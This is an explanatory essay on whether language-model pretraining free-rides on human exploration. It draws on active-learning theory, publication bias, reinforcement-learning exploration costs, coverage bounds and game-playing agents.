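# Whether passive pretraining free-rides on human exploration

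## The agent advantage, passive pretraining and the free-riding argument

A passive learner is a machine-learning system that trains on data whose selection it did not influence, such as a fixed collection of labelled photographs. An active learner chooses which data to obtain, by asking a question, running a test or taking an action and observing the result. The agent advantage is the claim, made by some writers on artificial intelligence, that systems able to choose their actions and observations learn better than systems that cannot.

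Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, look like a counterexample. They owe much of their ability to pretraining, the first and largest stage of their training, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of existing text. The training procedure compares the model's probabilities for the next word with the word that followed, adjusts the model slightly, and repeats this across an enormous body of text. During pretraining, the model cannot request a document, question its author or find out what would have happened if the author had tried something else.

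Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. *The Era of Exploration* (Jiang, 2025) describes it as a loop in which the system generates varied attempts and the training procedure then makes the good ones more likely and the bad ones less likely. Developers now usually apply it to language models after pretraining. It makes the models partly active learners, since people still choose the coding exercise or mathematics problem, but the model's own attempts determine what data it gets from working on it.

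Defenders of the agent advantage reply to the counterexample that the text exists because people explored. These people tried actions and gathered observations to learn what they did not know, then wrote down what they found. A language model trained on that record is free-riding, in the economist's sense of benefiting from work that others did. On this view, pretraining never tested the agent advantage, and the advantage will return when the record runs out. The reply is attractive, and it combines several different claims.

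### Gwern's case for agents

The independent writer Gwern Branwen gives the fullest statement of the agent advantage in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky's proposal that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, as a tool that calculates the best action and displays it, leaving a person to decide. Such a tool seems safer than an agent, which carries out the action itself. Gwern replied that tools would lose to agents commercially, because human approval slows them down, and that they would also be less intelligent.

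Gwern's shortest argument for the second point is that agents are a superset of tools. An agent can always decline to act and just answer questions, so it matches the tool where action is useless and does better where action helps. Gwern calls the proof trivial, but it requires that the agent have enough data to learn when acting is pointless and a long enough horizon to benefit from exploration. These conditions matter because the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool. Gwern concedes elsewhere in the essay that training with more freedom of action can require much more computation and sometimes more data, so an agent that would eventually do better may still do worse with the resources anyone actually has.

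The rest of his case concerns data. Most data points teach a learner very little, because it already predicts them well. Another thousand ordinary photographs of dogs barely help a classifier that already recognises dogs, but one example of a kind it has never seen may help a lot. A learner that can request such examples will often need far fewer overall.

Expert data leave out the situations that experts avoid. Gwern's example is the ladder in Go, a chase across the board whose outcome a competent player foresees. Players do not play out a hopeless ladder, so a program trained only on their games has hardly seen one and can respond badly when an opponent starts it. A bad response leads to a position even less like the training data, and the errors compound. An agent would have blundered into such positions during training and learned what to do there.

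Finally, Gwern argues that a passive system cannot improve on a fixed dataset. In Gwern's words, it "merely gives its best guess on the static current dataset". For example, a large file of random robot-arm movements probably contains no successful grip to learn from, because gripping an object takes a long, finely adjusted sequence. Collecting more random movements would mostly add more failures. An agent can instead test its best candidate movement, learn from the result and test a better one.

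The essay also contains an undeveloped version of the free-riding reply. Gwern imagines training a Go program on randomly generated boards and says this would work much less well than training on positions from human games, because human play concentrates on the tiny fraction of positions worth studying. His account implies that passive learning from human games does fairly well because the players had already done the searching.

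After the language model GPT-3 surprised him with its skill at imitating agents, Gwern added that imitation learning is itself "batch" reinforcement learning, which works from stored data instead of fresh trials. That would make language models a kind of agent after all. But Sergey Levine's *Offline RL and Large Language Models* distinguishes imitation, which copies the behaviour in the data, from offline (his term for batch) reinforcement learning, which uses the same data to estimate the reward for each action and picks the action with the highest estimate. Ordinary next-word prediction has no measure of reward. It makes the right answer to a calculus problem likelier than a wrong one only insofar as people typed it more often. Training on text that somebody has filtered for quality lies in between, since the filter acts partly as a reward. Gwern's remark is therefore true in that imitation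 yields a system that can produce behaviour, but it is doubtful as an account of how that system learns.

### Barak's intelligence forklift

In *GPT as an intelligence forklift* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak takes the opposing view. He proposes that intelligence can be separated from agency, just as strength can. A person driving a forklift can outlift a champion weightlifter, and nobody thinks the forklift has aims. Barak suggests that a pretrained model is a forklift for thinking, which a person or another AI system can drive.

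Barak argued that intelligence in AI systems rises with the computational resources used to build them. Training on static text allows trillions of small updates, and no developer could obtain that many by having a system act and wait for a reward. So the bulk of the intelligence must come from prediction. He attributed 99.9 per cent of the computation behind GPT-3.5 to its pretrained part and described the rest as a light adapter. He did not deny that agents are useful or that companies would build them. In his account, an AI stock trader built on GPT-4 would be an agent, but nearly all its intelligence would come from a component that had never traded anything.

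One weakness of this argument is that it infers a share of the credit from a share of the computation. A small final stage may supply an ability that the large one lacked. Jiang calls pretraining a massive upfront "exploration tax", meaning the computation a developer uses so that later trial and error starts from sensible guesses. Barak's 99.9 per cent also leaves out the labour of the people who produced the text, and the earlier exploration it describes in laboratories, failed businesses and abandoned proofs.

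The figure is also out of date. In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, Toby Ord dates the era of scaling by pretraining to 2018–2023 and describes a massive shift to reinforcement learning since. According to SemiAnalysis, in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on one base model, GPT-4o, so that for 18 months its gains came from later training alone. OpenAI has published measurements of how well its base models predict text, and these partly fit this account. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Zvi reads them as showing little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, and then clear improvement again from GPT-5.3 onwards. (OpenAI admits that the sample of test text was small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact.) After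 this, it is hard to maintain that prediction accounts for practically all of a model's capability. But these runs of reinforcement learning still began from a pretrained model, and Jiang thinks they would be practically impossible without one.

### Three claims inside the free-riding reply

The reply to Barak comes apart into three claims, which can be true or false separately:

- Provenance: the text records the results of human exploration.
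- Postponement: the success of pretraining therefore leaves the agent advantage standing.
- Ceiling: going past the human frontier, the limit of what any person has so far found out or can do in a field, needs new data from acting in the world.

Provenance is nearly beyond dispute as a historical claim, since people did run the experiments. The claim that matters is causal: text is good training data because exploration shaped it, and a record of equal size that no explorer had shaped would teach much less. Levine (2025), in *Language Models in Plato's Cave*, offers some evidence for this. He argues that models that predict video have not matched models that predict text because text let language models copy parts of human thinking without having to work out the world as humans did. But video differs from text in other ways. It takes far more data to hold the same information, and people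 choose where to point cameras, so exploration shapes video too.

Gwern's Go example suggests a cleaner test. Researchers could record one set of games between players who are trying to win and another of the same size between players who move at random, then train identical predictors on each. If the predictor trained on random games played as well as the other, the causal form of the provenance claim would be false for Go. The same design would work in any environment researchers can log.

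If the free-riding argument holds, it shows that somebody had to explore, but not that a system learns better by doing its own exploring, which is what the agent advantage claims. A chemistry student with a textbook and no laboratory will learn more in a year than one with a laboratory and no textbook, although everything in the textbook came out of a laboratory. Where records are easy to copy, one party can explore and another can learn, and the learner may never do better by exploring for itself. Barak summarises his position as the view that tools and agents specialise, which is consistent with the data having come from exploration. To conclude that the agent advantage is postponed, one needs the further premise that a system which has absorbed the record gains more from choosing its next data than from receiving data someone else chose, for the same total resources.

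That premise can be tested with three identical copies of a pretrained model, given equal budgets. The first copy chooses its further data, the second gets data picked at random, and the third trains on exactly what the first chose. If the second does as well as the first, there was no agent advantage to postpone. If the second does worse but the third does as well as the first, then well-chosen data are valuable but the learner need not choose them itself, and free-riding could continue indefinitely as long as somebody keeps exploring.

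The industry's recent shift toward reinforcement learning is weaker evidence for postponement than it looks. A product head at the data company Scale AI told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of its training work now involves reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. That shows where customers spend money, but it doesn't compare reinforcement learning with passive pretraining for the same amount of computation. Ord's estimate counts against agents, since it implies that reinforcement learning needs about 10,000 times more computation to match the gain from using 100 times more when running the finished model. Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, responds that there is little data on this kind of scaling. Actions are also much easier to repeat in some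 fields than in others. Dwarkesh, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, notes that a thousand copies of a model can work on identical copies of a programming task but cannot all practice the same purchase on Amazon's website. He thinks this helps explain why models have improved more slowly at using ordinary software than at coding. If he is right, the agent advantage depends on how easily the learner can repeat its trials, and there may be no general verdict for or against it.

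The ceiling claim is stronger than the postponement claim, because a system that learns more slowly or less efficiently may still reach the same level. Gwern once made the ceiling claim flatly about language models, writing in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation* that their text "cannot improve on the training data" because their training aims only at realistic continuations. But producing a realistic continuation can be difficult. A scientific paper gives its method before its result, so a model that predicts the result has to work out what the author read off an instrument.

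Levine describes another way a system could outperform the experts whose data it learns from. In the logs of a technical-support desk, one expert calms angry customers but fails to fix the fault, while another fixes faults but annoys people. Offline reinforcement learning could in principle combine their skills and resolve cases that no single expert resolved, without new data. A third way is to have a program generate new experience from known rules, as DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo did by playing against itself.

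The ceiling claim would be false if a system with a frozen record and no contact with the world produced a result that no person had reached, and a later check confirmed it. The claim seems most vulnerable where the answer already follows from what people know, as with an unproved theorem. It is much safer for facts that the record doesn't settle, such as whether an untested drug harms the liver. Even for those facts, the claim doesn't specify who must act. If people run the trial and add the results to the record, a passive learner can train on them, so the ceiling claim could be true and the agent advantage still false of the machine.

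### Whether anything could refute the argument

Defenders of the agent advantage credit agency when an active learner succeeds, and credit the human agents who made the data when a passive learner succeeds. An obvious objection is that the agent advantage predicts nothing if both results count in its favour.

The complaint applies to much of the actual debate. In *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, an online discussion from 2023, one participant gave Karnofsky points for foreseeing generative AI but judged that Gwern was winning, because developers were turning the same models into agents. Gwern defines "actions" so broadly that hardly any successful system could serve as a counterexample. He includes the attention mechanism by which a network weights parts of its input, the choice of a learning rate and the design of the network itself. He also suggests that Google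 Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, is secretly an agent because its operators keep testing changes on its users. Barak's side can likewise credit the forklift with any achievement by an agent built on a pretrained model.

The solution is to decide whose choices count before looking at the result. The agent advantage is about the learner, so only data that the learner itself selected should count for it, and a passive model's success on a given budget has to count against it, whoever wrote the text. Human exploration is then part of the data's provenance, which also needs a limit. If every record made by a person or an instrument qualifies as exploration, provenance is as empty as the complaint alleges. To have content, it must cover only data that someone gathered in response to earlier results, such as a chemist's next experiment but not the hourly logs of an unattended weather station.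 On these terms, a defender can still say that language models free-ride, but has to accept that successful free-riding is evidence against the need to explore for oneself.

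## How human exploration becomes training text

Suppose a chemist wants to know how much hardener it takes to make a liquid resin set. She measures doses on a scale from 0, for no hardener, to 1, for the most that will dissolve. She knows that if one dose works, every larger dose works too, so there is a threshold somewhere between 0 and 1. To test a dose, she mixes a batch, leaves it overnight and checks whether it has gone solid.

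The batch at 0.5 stays liquid, so the threshold must be higher and she tries 0.75. That batch sets, so she tries 0.625, halfway between the two. Each batch halves the range where the threshold can be. After ten batches the range is 1/1,024 of its original length, and she knows the threshold lies between 0.6367 and 0.6377.

Very little of this reaches a language model. She never mentions the extra batches that a wet beaker spoiled. Her article gives the threshold as 0.637, with one sentence on the method. Other chemists cite the article, an editor copies the number into a handbook table, and suppliers copy it from the handbook. Years later an AI company's crawler downloads some of these pages, and the company's software removes duplicates and anything that looks like junk. The rest goes into the pretraining data, and training makes the model slightly more likely to continue a sentence about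 that resin with "0.637".

People made choices at every step, but only those that responded to earlier results, such as the move from 0.5 to 0.75, count as exploration in the narrow sense. The handbook editor's decision to print the number doesn't count, though it may have a larger effect on how often the number appears in a model's training text.

### What a well-chosen trial is worth

A passive learner on the same problem would get batches at random doses, each labelled solid or liquid. Only the highest dose that stayed liquid and the lowest dose that set help locate the threshold. With 1,000 random batches, each of these two doses is on average about 0.001 from the threshold. Locating the threshold to within a distance ε takes on the order of 1/ε random batches, but only about log₂(1/ε) chosen ones. A precision of a thousandth therefore takes roughly 1,000 random batches or 10 chosen ones,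 and a precision of a millionth takes roughly a million or 20.

This is a standard example of active learning, and it strongly supports Gwern's point that some data are worth far more than others.

But someone who reads the chemist's notebook gets the answer without running any experiments. He doesn't need all ten entries, because "liquid at 0.6367" and "solid at 0.6377" locate the threshold to the same precision. A teaching set is a set of labelled examples that rules out every answer except the right one. Sally Goldman and Michael Kearns studied how large such sets have to be in *On the Complexity of Teaching* (1995). For a threshold, two examples are enough at any chosen precision, but a teacher can pick those two only if she already knows the answer.

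So the same fact costs about 1,000 examples from chance, 10 from one's own experiments and 2 from a teacher. The theorems that favour active learners compare them with learners who receive random examples. They don't cover a learner whose examples come from somebody who has finished the search, and a language model training on a chemistry handbook is much closer to that position. (It is not quite in that position, since nobody picked the handbook's sentences with the model's gaps in mind, and they sit among billions of irrelevant ones.)

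The reader's advantage mostly disappears with the next resin, whose threshold nobody has located. If resins of this family usually have thresholds within the same eighth of the line, the notebook saves an experimenter three batches out of ten. It saves almost none for someone who receives random batches, because he could already predict the results of seven-eighths of them. A careful reader could learn the method of halving from the notebook, but he would need a laboratory to use it. The published article reports only a single number, so it hardly shows the method at all.

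### Where choosing stops helping

Finding a threshold is an unusually easy search problem. A yes-or-no answer can at best halve the list of possibilities, so no strategy can guarantee to identify one of n possibilities in fewer than about log₂ n questions, and a threshold can be found in about that many. Lecture notes from the University of Washington contrast this with finding a needle in a haystack, where exactly one of n positions gives a yes. Each no eliminates only one position, so no strategy beats exhaustive search.

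Many problems lie somewhere between these extremes. Suppose the resin sets only within a window of doses, because too much hardener ruins it just as too little does. When a batch stays liquid, the chemist can't tell whether to use more hardener or less, so she can't start halving until she happens to hit the window. If the window covers a tenth of the range of doses, she needs about ten random tries to find it, and then two halving searches of at most ten batches each to locate its ends. If it covers a thousandth, she needs about a thousand tries to find it. A method guaranteed to work for every possible window therefore needs about as many batches as random sampling.

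*The true sample complexity of active learning* (Balcan, Hanneke and Vaughan, 2010) showed that active learning often helps with such problems if one counts queries differently, although for years this argument had looked like a proof that it couldn't. The paper holds the window fixed while the required precision increases. Finding the window then takes a fixed number of queries, and the number of further queries grows only with the logarithm of the precision. This is a real gain, but the chemist doesn't know the window's width in advance, so after 200 liquid batches she can't tell whether the window is narrow or doesn't exist.

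If somebody gives the experimenter one dose that works, she can skip the long search and start halving. One line in the record can thus save a thousand trials, but only for someone who can run the next ones. The window problem is a small model of how reading and experimenting can complement each other, which the usual comparisons between active and passive learners tend to hide.

The same pattern appears when each example has d measurements, the data are spread evenly around a centre, and a flat boundary separates the two classes. If the boundary passes through the centre, a learner that chooses which examples to have labelled needs exponentially fewer labels than one that doesn't. But if the boundary can lie anywhere, choosing barely helps for some boundaries, even with two measurements. These boundaries cut off only a sliver of the data, and the learner first has to find an example in that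 sliver by chance.

Real experiments are also noisy, and the noise tends to be worst where results are most informative. Near the threshold, a trace of moisture may decide whether a batch sets, and one wrong result sends the halving search into the wrong half. Finding even a nearly shortest series of questions for an arbitrary problem can be computationally intractable. Still, Hanneke and Yang (2015) note that active learning has often significantly reduced the time and effort of labelling data, and they cite Burr Settles's 2012 survey for the applications.

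### Building a dataset as exploration

These results assume there is already a pool of unlabelled examples to choose from. In *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022) ask how that pool was collected. They describe learning as two loops. The inner loop trains a model on the current data, perhaps concentrating on the examples the model gets wrong. The outer loop finds new data, which they call active collection. They use the term "generalized exploration" for a search through the full space of possible training data, beyond any one dataset or simulator.

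A reinforcement-learning system that tries unusual moves in a fixed simulator is exploring by the usual definition, but on their account it stays in the inner loop, because it only changes how often it has each experience the simulator can produce. Supervised learning on a fixed dataset has the same limit. They write that both methods "implicitly presuppose that the problem of active collection has been solved".

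In practice, people decide piecemeal what training data to collect. Jiang and colleagues give the example of engineers who find that a virtual assistant does badly on song lyrics and send a web crawler to gather lyrics. They call this offline collection and criticize it for depending largely on human expertise and ad hoc fixes, which make it expensive and open to human bias.

Letting a model gather data through its own use does not guarantee that it will keep exploring. In their example, an assistant finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often and its next round of training contains more Amazon pages. Eventually it never looks anywhere else, though it is still acting constantly. This is a problem for a simple version of the agent advantage, because the assistant's own actions determine its data, yet it would do better if a person chose the data for it.

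Under this framework, "human exploration" includes two ways of choosing data, which respond to different kinds of ignorance. The chemist's tenth batch was the most useful one for a person who had the results of the other nine. She wasn't trying to fill gaps in a language model's knowledge, and she never wrote down what she and her readers took for granted. The engineer with the crawler does respond to the model's failures, but can only fetch what somebody has already recorded.

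Jiang and colleagues conclude that any finite dataset is incomplete and, because it is fixed, goes out of date. That is surely right, but to judge how serious the incompleteness is, we need to know which omissions do damage. The record leaves out an infinite number of facts about the chemist's laboratory, and almost none of them matter.

### What the record leaves out

Some omissions are harmless. The chemist could publish only her last liquid batch and her last solid one, because a reader can infer that every dose below the liquid one stays liquid and every dose above the solid one sets.

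Drug trials have no such structure, so no one can deduce an unpublished failure from a published success. Companies seeking approval for a drug in the United States give their trial results to the Food and Drug Administration, whether or not a journal publishes them. In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Erick Turner and colleagues compared the agency's files with the journals. The agency had judged 38 of 74 trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the 36 negative or doubtful trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a way that made them look positive, and 3 were published as negative or doubtful. Someone who read only the journals would have counted 94 per cent of the published trials as successes, while the agency judged 51 per cent of all 74 positive.

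A model trained on all those journal articles would learn the error, and training on more articles selected the same way would not remove it. Turner's group has since published the correction, so it is now in the record too. But they needed a second archive that did not depend on the journals' choices, and most fields don't have one.

The text also leaves out the experimenter's reasons. The chemist's article doesn't explain why she tested this hardener rather than others, or what made her suspect the wet beaker. A reader needs those explanations to learn how to choose experiments, though not to learn the threshold. Sergey Levine, who works on robots at Physical Intelligence, gave a related example on the Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Someone who watches recordings of assorted sports for a year, and only then hears that he is going to play tennis, has mostly wasted the year because he didn't know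 what to look for.

The record also lacks skills that nobody puts into words, such as how the chemist stirs without trapping air. Robotics gives some idea of how much is missing. Text and pictures from the web give robots a fair amount of common sense, such as that a floor with a "slippery" sign is risky to walk on, but they don't teach the movements themselves. Levine's company has had to collect its own data from working robots, and he estimated that this dataset is one to two orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train models on text and images together.

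The robots also showed what a model can learn from a less edited record. One of them, folding laundry, picked up two T-shirts by mistake and threw the extra one back into the bin. Another stood a shopping bag upright after it tipped over. Nobody had deliberately collected examples of these corrections. Levine mainly credits large-scale training, which lets a model combine familiar behaviours in new ways, but he also supposes that an operator had once picked up a fallen bag. If so, the slip stayed in the recordings because nobody edited them the way an author edits an article.

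The written record includes many failed attempts in programming but rather few in wet chemistry. Programmers who ask for help online usually paste in the code that didn't work, and public bug reports contain little except failures.

Finally, an item can be in the record and still have little effect on the model. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi point out that a statistical model trained for good average performance gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones, and may give no sign when a situation is rare. New findings are rare in the record because nobody has had time to copy them, so passive training is likely to absorb the part nearest the human frontier worst.

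### Traces of thought and traces of culture

Levine argues that text works as well as it does, despite all these losses, because writers have already done much of the hard work of deciding what to notice. In his example, a system that has to predict everything in view of a camera pointed out of a window could spend unlimited effort on the physics of the clouds and never model the pedestrians. In text, a person has already reduced the scene to what people care about. The resin handbook has a column for dose but none for the colour of the beaker, so a reader gets that selection along with the number.

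Levine claims that language models copy parts of human thinking. If so, the fact that a simple training method gives models abilities like those of a mind doesn't imply that minds learn by that method, since the minds being copied may have learned in some other way. The inference is tempting because scientists tend to think a simple theory is correct when it predicts a great deal, as Hooke's law does for springs.

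A rival account is the "Platonic representation hypothesis" of a team at MIT, described in Quanta Magazine, which holds that very different models converge towards a shared internal picture of the world behind their data. Language and vision models would align because text and images both reflect the same world. This challenges Levine's account somewhat, since a model trained on photographs has far less human thought to copy. But the two accounts could explain different abilities. Convergence might explain why models group cats with dogs, and copying might explain how they set out a proof.

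Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, focus on what people have made and shared rather than on how they think, which is Levine's focus. They compare large models to writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, all of which let people use information that others gathered. A market price, for example, summarizes what thousands of buyers and sellers know but loses most of the detail. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly interacting with thousands of earlier job applicants. Elsewhere, Shalizi (2025) more bluntly calls the models a new form of information retrieval.

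This is the free-riding argument in social science terms. The group states its premise: "Without innovation, there would be no point to imitation." People can perceive a changing world, act on it and revise their beliefs, and the technologies pass on the results.

"Retrieval" seems too weak a word. Levine mentions that a language model can write a recipe in the International Phonetic Alphabet, which people use almost exclusively in dictionaries, to show how single words are pronounced. There was presumably no such recipe to retrieve. Farrell and colleagues can accommodate this, because they say that models reorganise and reconstruct what they summarise. They even suggest using models to find patterns in human knowledge that no single person can see. Their account therefore supports the claim that the information came from people, but it doesn't imply that a model can't go beyond what people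 have already worked out.

### Text that records no experiment

If the causal form of the provenance claim is right, text not shaped by exploration should be poor training material. Star catalogues are a useful test. An astronomer who measures every star above a certain brightness works through the sky in order, regardless of the previous night's readings, so this isn't exploration in the narrow sense. Yet in 1718 Edmond Halley compared the positions in Ptolemy's catalogue with recent ones and found that several bright stars, including Sirius and Arcturus, had moved, something the ancient observers had not been testing for.

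A defender of the free-riding argument can fairly reply that somebody had to build the instruments and decide that positions were worth recording. But those few choices led to a thousand entries, and the entries contain the discovery. Levine's account doesn't fit the case well either, because columns of coordinates contain almost no reasoning to copy.

Routine reports are closer to what Farrell and colleagues describe. A harbour clerk, for example, logs each ship's arrival because the rules require it. A model trained on enough of these logs could learn that ships run late in January, although nobody had set out to discover it. But if the form has no column for the cause of a delay, adding more logs won't provide that information.

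Fiction is the hardest kind of text to explain as a product of exploration and the easiest to explain on Levine's account. A novelist can describe a poisoning without having poisoned anyone. She draws on what she understands about jealousy, money and kitchens, and a model that predicts her sentences well has to capture some of that understanding. Counting her whole life as exploration would make the term so broad that it excluded nothing. Fiction can also mislead a model. Characters who lose their memory after a blow to the head usually recover it after a second blow, and the model has to learn from other text that this happens only in stories.

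A researcher could measure how much each kind of writing contributes by training the same model on several corpora of equal size, each lacking one kind (experimental reports, surveys and logs, or fiction), and testing each trained model on the same wide range of questions. If removing the experimental reports worsened only the answers about experiments, then exploration would account for many of the facts models learn but not for their general ability.

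## How much exploration pretraining saves later reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can make a good attempt more likely only after the system has produced one. For example, a puzzle might have a 20-step solution, with 10 options at each step and a checker that tests only the finished answer. If only one sequence is right, a system that chooses at random needs about 10²⁰ tries on average to find it. At a billion tries a second, that would take about 3,000 years.

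If pretraining gives each right step a probability of 0.8, a 20-step attempt succeeds with probability 0.8²⁰, or about 1.15 per cent, so the first success comes after about 87 tries on average. Reinforcing each success then makes the right steps more likely, so further successes come more often. Once each right step has a probability of 0.9, about one attempt in eight succeeds.

Now suppose that one of the 20 steps is absent from the record, and the pretrained model gives it a probability of one in a million. The expected number of tries rises to about 70 million. A random guesser would pick that step one time in ten, so the pretrained model is 100,000 times less likely to pick it than a random guesser is.

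How much the gap costs depends partly on how the system explores. If it could tell which step was the trouble and chose at random there, it would need about 700 tries. If it couldn't tell, and each attempt randomised one step picked by chance, it would need about 14,000. Jiang notes that exploration in language models is usually much simpler than this: the model samples from its own probabilities, perhaps with a setting that makes it a little more adventurous. (Randomising is also harder in real text, which offers tens of thousands of options at each word and doesn't mark where a step begins.)

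*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) analyses how failed attempts affect training in GRPO, a widely used algorithm. The model makes a group of attempts at each problem, and a verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0. An attempt's "advantage" is the difference between its score and the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training moves probability towards attempts with positive advantages. If one attempt in a group of eight succeeds, its advantage is about +2.6, and each of the seven failures has an advantage of about −0.4. If all eight fail, every advantage is zero because every score equals the average, and the model learns nothing from the problem.

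In the puzzle, the pretrained model produces a useful group about one time in eleven when no step is missing, and about one time in nine million when one is.

### The cost of starting from nothing

To show what a developer would face without paying the "exploration tax" of pretraining, Jiang cites a lower bound from Dann and Brunskill (2015), in *Sample Complexity of Episodic Fixed-Horizon Reinforcement Learning*. It applies to problems small enough to list every situation and every action in a table. Leaving out a logarithmic term, the number of complete attempts, or episodes, that a learner needs is at least of the order of

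SAH²/ε²

where S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions available in each, H is the number of steps in an episode, and ε is how far the learner's average score may fall short of the best possible one. With 100 situations, 4 actions, 10 steps and a permitted shortfall of 1 point, the formula gives 40,000 episodes, up to a constant. Halving the permitted shortfall quadruples the number.

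For a language model, every possible preceding text is a separate situation, and every possible next word or word fragment is an action. Counted this way, even the 20-step puzzle has more than 10¹⁹ situations. This is why Jiang thinks reinforcement learning on language needs to start from a pretrained model.

I would put less weight on the formula than on the puzzle.

A lower bound of this kind applies to the hardest problem of a given size, in which nothing learned in one situation helps in another. Most real problems have more structure, and Jiang says that random sampling works reasonably well on many Atari games. The bound therefore implies that a learner needs some source of structure, but the source needn't be human writing.

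Jiang also uses the tax to explain distillation, in which a small model trains on worked solutions from a larger one. Small models reason much better afterwards. Jiang's explanation is that they rarely found good solutions by themselves, and distillation lets them benefit from the tax the larger model's developer already paid. He therefore disputes the inference some people draw, that size hardly matters for reasoning, because the small models needed the larger one's solutions. On his account, the small model also free-rides on human exploration, through the larger model.

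### Coverage as a measure of the saving

Coverage is the probability a model already gives to good solutions before trial and error begins. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, turn it into a coefficient:

C = the largest value of π\*(y|x) / π₀(y|x)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response, π₀ is the response's probability under the base model, and π\* is its probability under the best model that training could reach. The best model has the highest average reward after subtracting a penalty, with weight β, for differing from the base model. A large C means poor coverage. If the penalty is small, C is about 87 in the puzzle without the gap and about 70 million with it.

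Foster and colleagues count two costs separately: how many responses the algorithm draws from the model, and how many of them somebody has to grade. Their main lower bound concerns the drawing. Any algorithm in their framework must draw at least on the order of

min{C, exp(R/β)}

responses, where R is the range of the rewards, unless it has a sizeable fraction of all possible responses graded. The proof hides one rewarding response among many. An algorithm can search blindly through the model's possible settings, which takes exponentially long in the number of features d, or it can keep drawing from the base model until the hidden response turns up.

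Learning can require far fewer grades than responses. The SpannerSampling algorithm draws many responses but has a pair graded only when its internal features in the model differ enough from those of pairs already graded. It then estimates the reward from those grades and uses the estimate to pick further responses. The number of grades grows roughly with d²/min{ε, β} and doesn't depend on C. The number of responses drawn grows with C times the square of the number of grades.

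This is a precise but modest version of the agent advantage. A learner that chooses which candidates to test can need far fewer tests than one that submits whatever it produces, which matters when each test takes a night in the chemist's laboratory. But it still has to generate the candidates, and the base model determines how long that takes.

The theorems cover a simplified model in which, in effect, training adjusts only the last layer. Foster and colleagues show that, under a further assumption, the amount of exploration needed when exploring step by step depends on the coverage of single steps instead of whole responses. In the puzzle, the missing step multiplies the exploration needed by a million, and the other 19 steps together multiply it by about 70. A method that could restart from the middle of a solution would avoid most of the factor of 70, but not the factor of a million.

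Pretraining aims at predicting the next word, so it is not obvious why it should produce coverage at all. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, offer an explanation. They define a coverage profile:

Cov(N) = the probability that π_D(y|x) / π̂(y|x) ≥ N

when y comes from the source of the training data. π_D is the source's probability for the response and π̂ is the model's. The profile is the share of responses to which the model gives no more than 1/N of the probability they deserve, so lower is better. They prove that a good profile is necessary and sufficient for Best-of-N, a method that generates N answers and keeps the best one.

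The obvious bound on this quantity uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the same ratio, but it is useless for long answers. Chen and colleagues prove that Cov(N) is at most KL/log(N/e). To get the failure rate down to ε, N may have to be about exp(KL/ε), and the divergence over a whole response generally grows with its length.

Their main theorem does better. For a model fitted to n examples, Cov(N) is at most of the order of

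(1/log N) · [log M(ε)/n + ε] + [log M(c·log N) + log(1/δ)]/n

for whichever ε makes this smallest. M(a) is the number of models needed to approximate every model in the class to within a in log-probability, δ is the permitted chance that the bound fails, and c is a constant. The length of the response no longer appears explicitly. The reason is that the prediction loss charges a model about log N each time the training data contain a response to which it gave 1/N of the right probability. A model with many such failures would fit the data worse than its rivals, so training would not select it.

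The theorem allows a model to miss rare tricks entirely. Suppose a trick appears in one solution in a million and the training set has 100,000 solutions. There is a 90 per cent chance that the set doesn't contain the trick, and the best-fitting model may then give it a probability of zero. If so, the coverage profile barely changes, because only one response in a million is affected, but the model can't solve any problem that requires the trick.

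Chen and colleagues assume that the training data cover the task, and they see "little hope" of good coverage otherwise. On their account, a model's coverage comes from its corpus, which is close to a mathematical statement of free-riding. They also trained models on a graph-reasoning task and found that coverage could get worse while the divergence improved. Measurements of how well a base model predicts text, such as those OpenAI published, are therefore only a rough guide to how much trial and error the model will save.

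### Games learned with and without human data

Games allow a more direct comparison, because developers can also train an agent without human data. OpenAI's Video PreTraining (2022) began with contractors who played Minecraft while software logged their keystrokes and mouse movements. Researchers trained one model to infer these inputs from the footage, used it to label a far larger collection of online videos, and trained a second model on those videos to imitate the players. Reinforcement learning starting from the second model produced an agent that could craft a diamond pickaxe, which requires a long chain of intermediate tools, while the same training from a random start made almost no progress.

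DeepMind's AlphaStar (2019), which reached the top league of human players in StarCraft II, also began by imitating recorded games. Its developers continued to use the human data during reinforcement learning to keep the agent's strategies close to those people play, and found that the agent was much weaker without the human data.

DreamerV3, a system by Danijar Hafner and colleagues, collected diamonds in Minecraft without any demonstrations, which showed that human data is less necessary for long tasks than those results suggested. It learned to predict the consequences of its own actions and trained largely on the predicted outcomes. AlphaGo Zero had already learned Go without human games, but Go is a much simpler environment than Minecraft.

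The two Minecraft results are hard to compare directly. Making a diamond pickaxe takes more steps than getting a diamond, and OpenAI's agent had to craft items by using a mouse in the game's menus, while DreamerV3 could craft an item with one command. DreamerV3 also received a reward for each of a series of items on the way to the diamond. People chose that series, so the reward supplied some human knowledge. In the 20-step puzzle, a checker that approved or rejected each step would cut the random guesser's task from about 10²⁰ tries to at most 200. Stepwise feedback can therefore save nearly as much exploration as pretraining does, provided that somebody knows the steps well enough to reward them and the learner can tolerate frequent failure.

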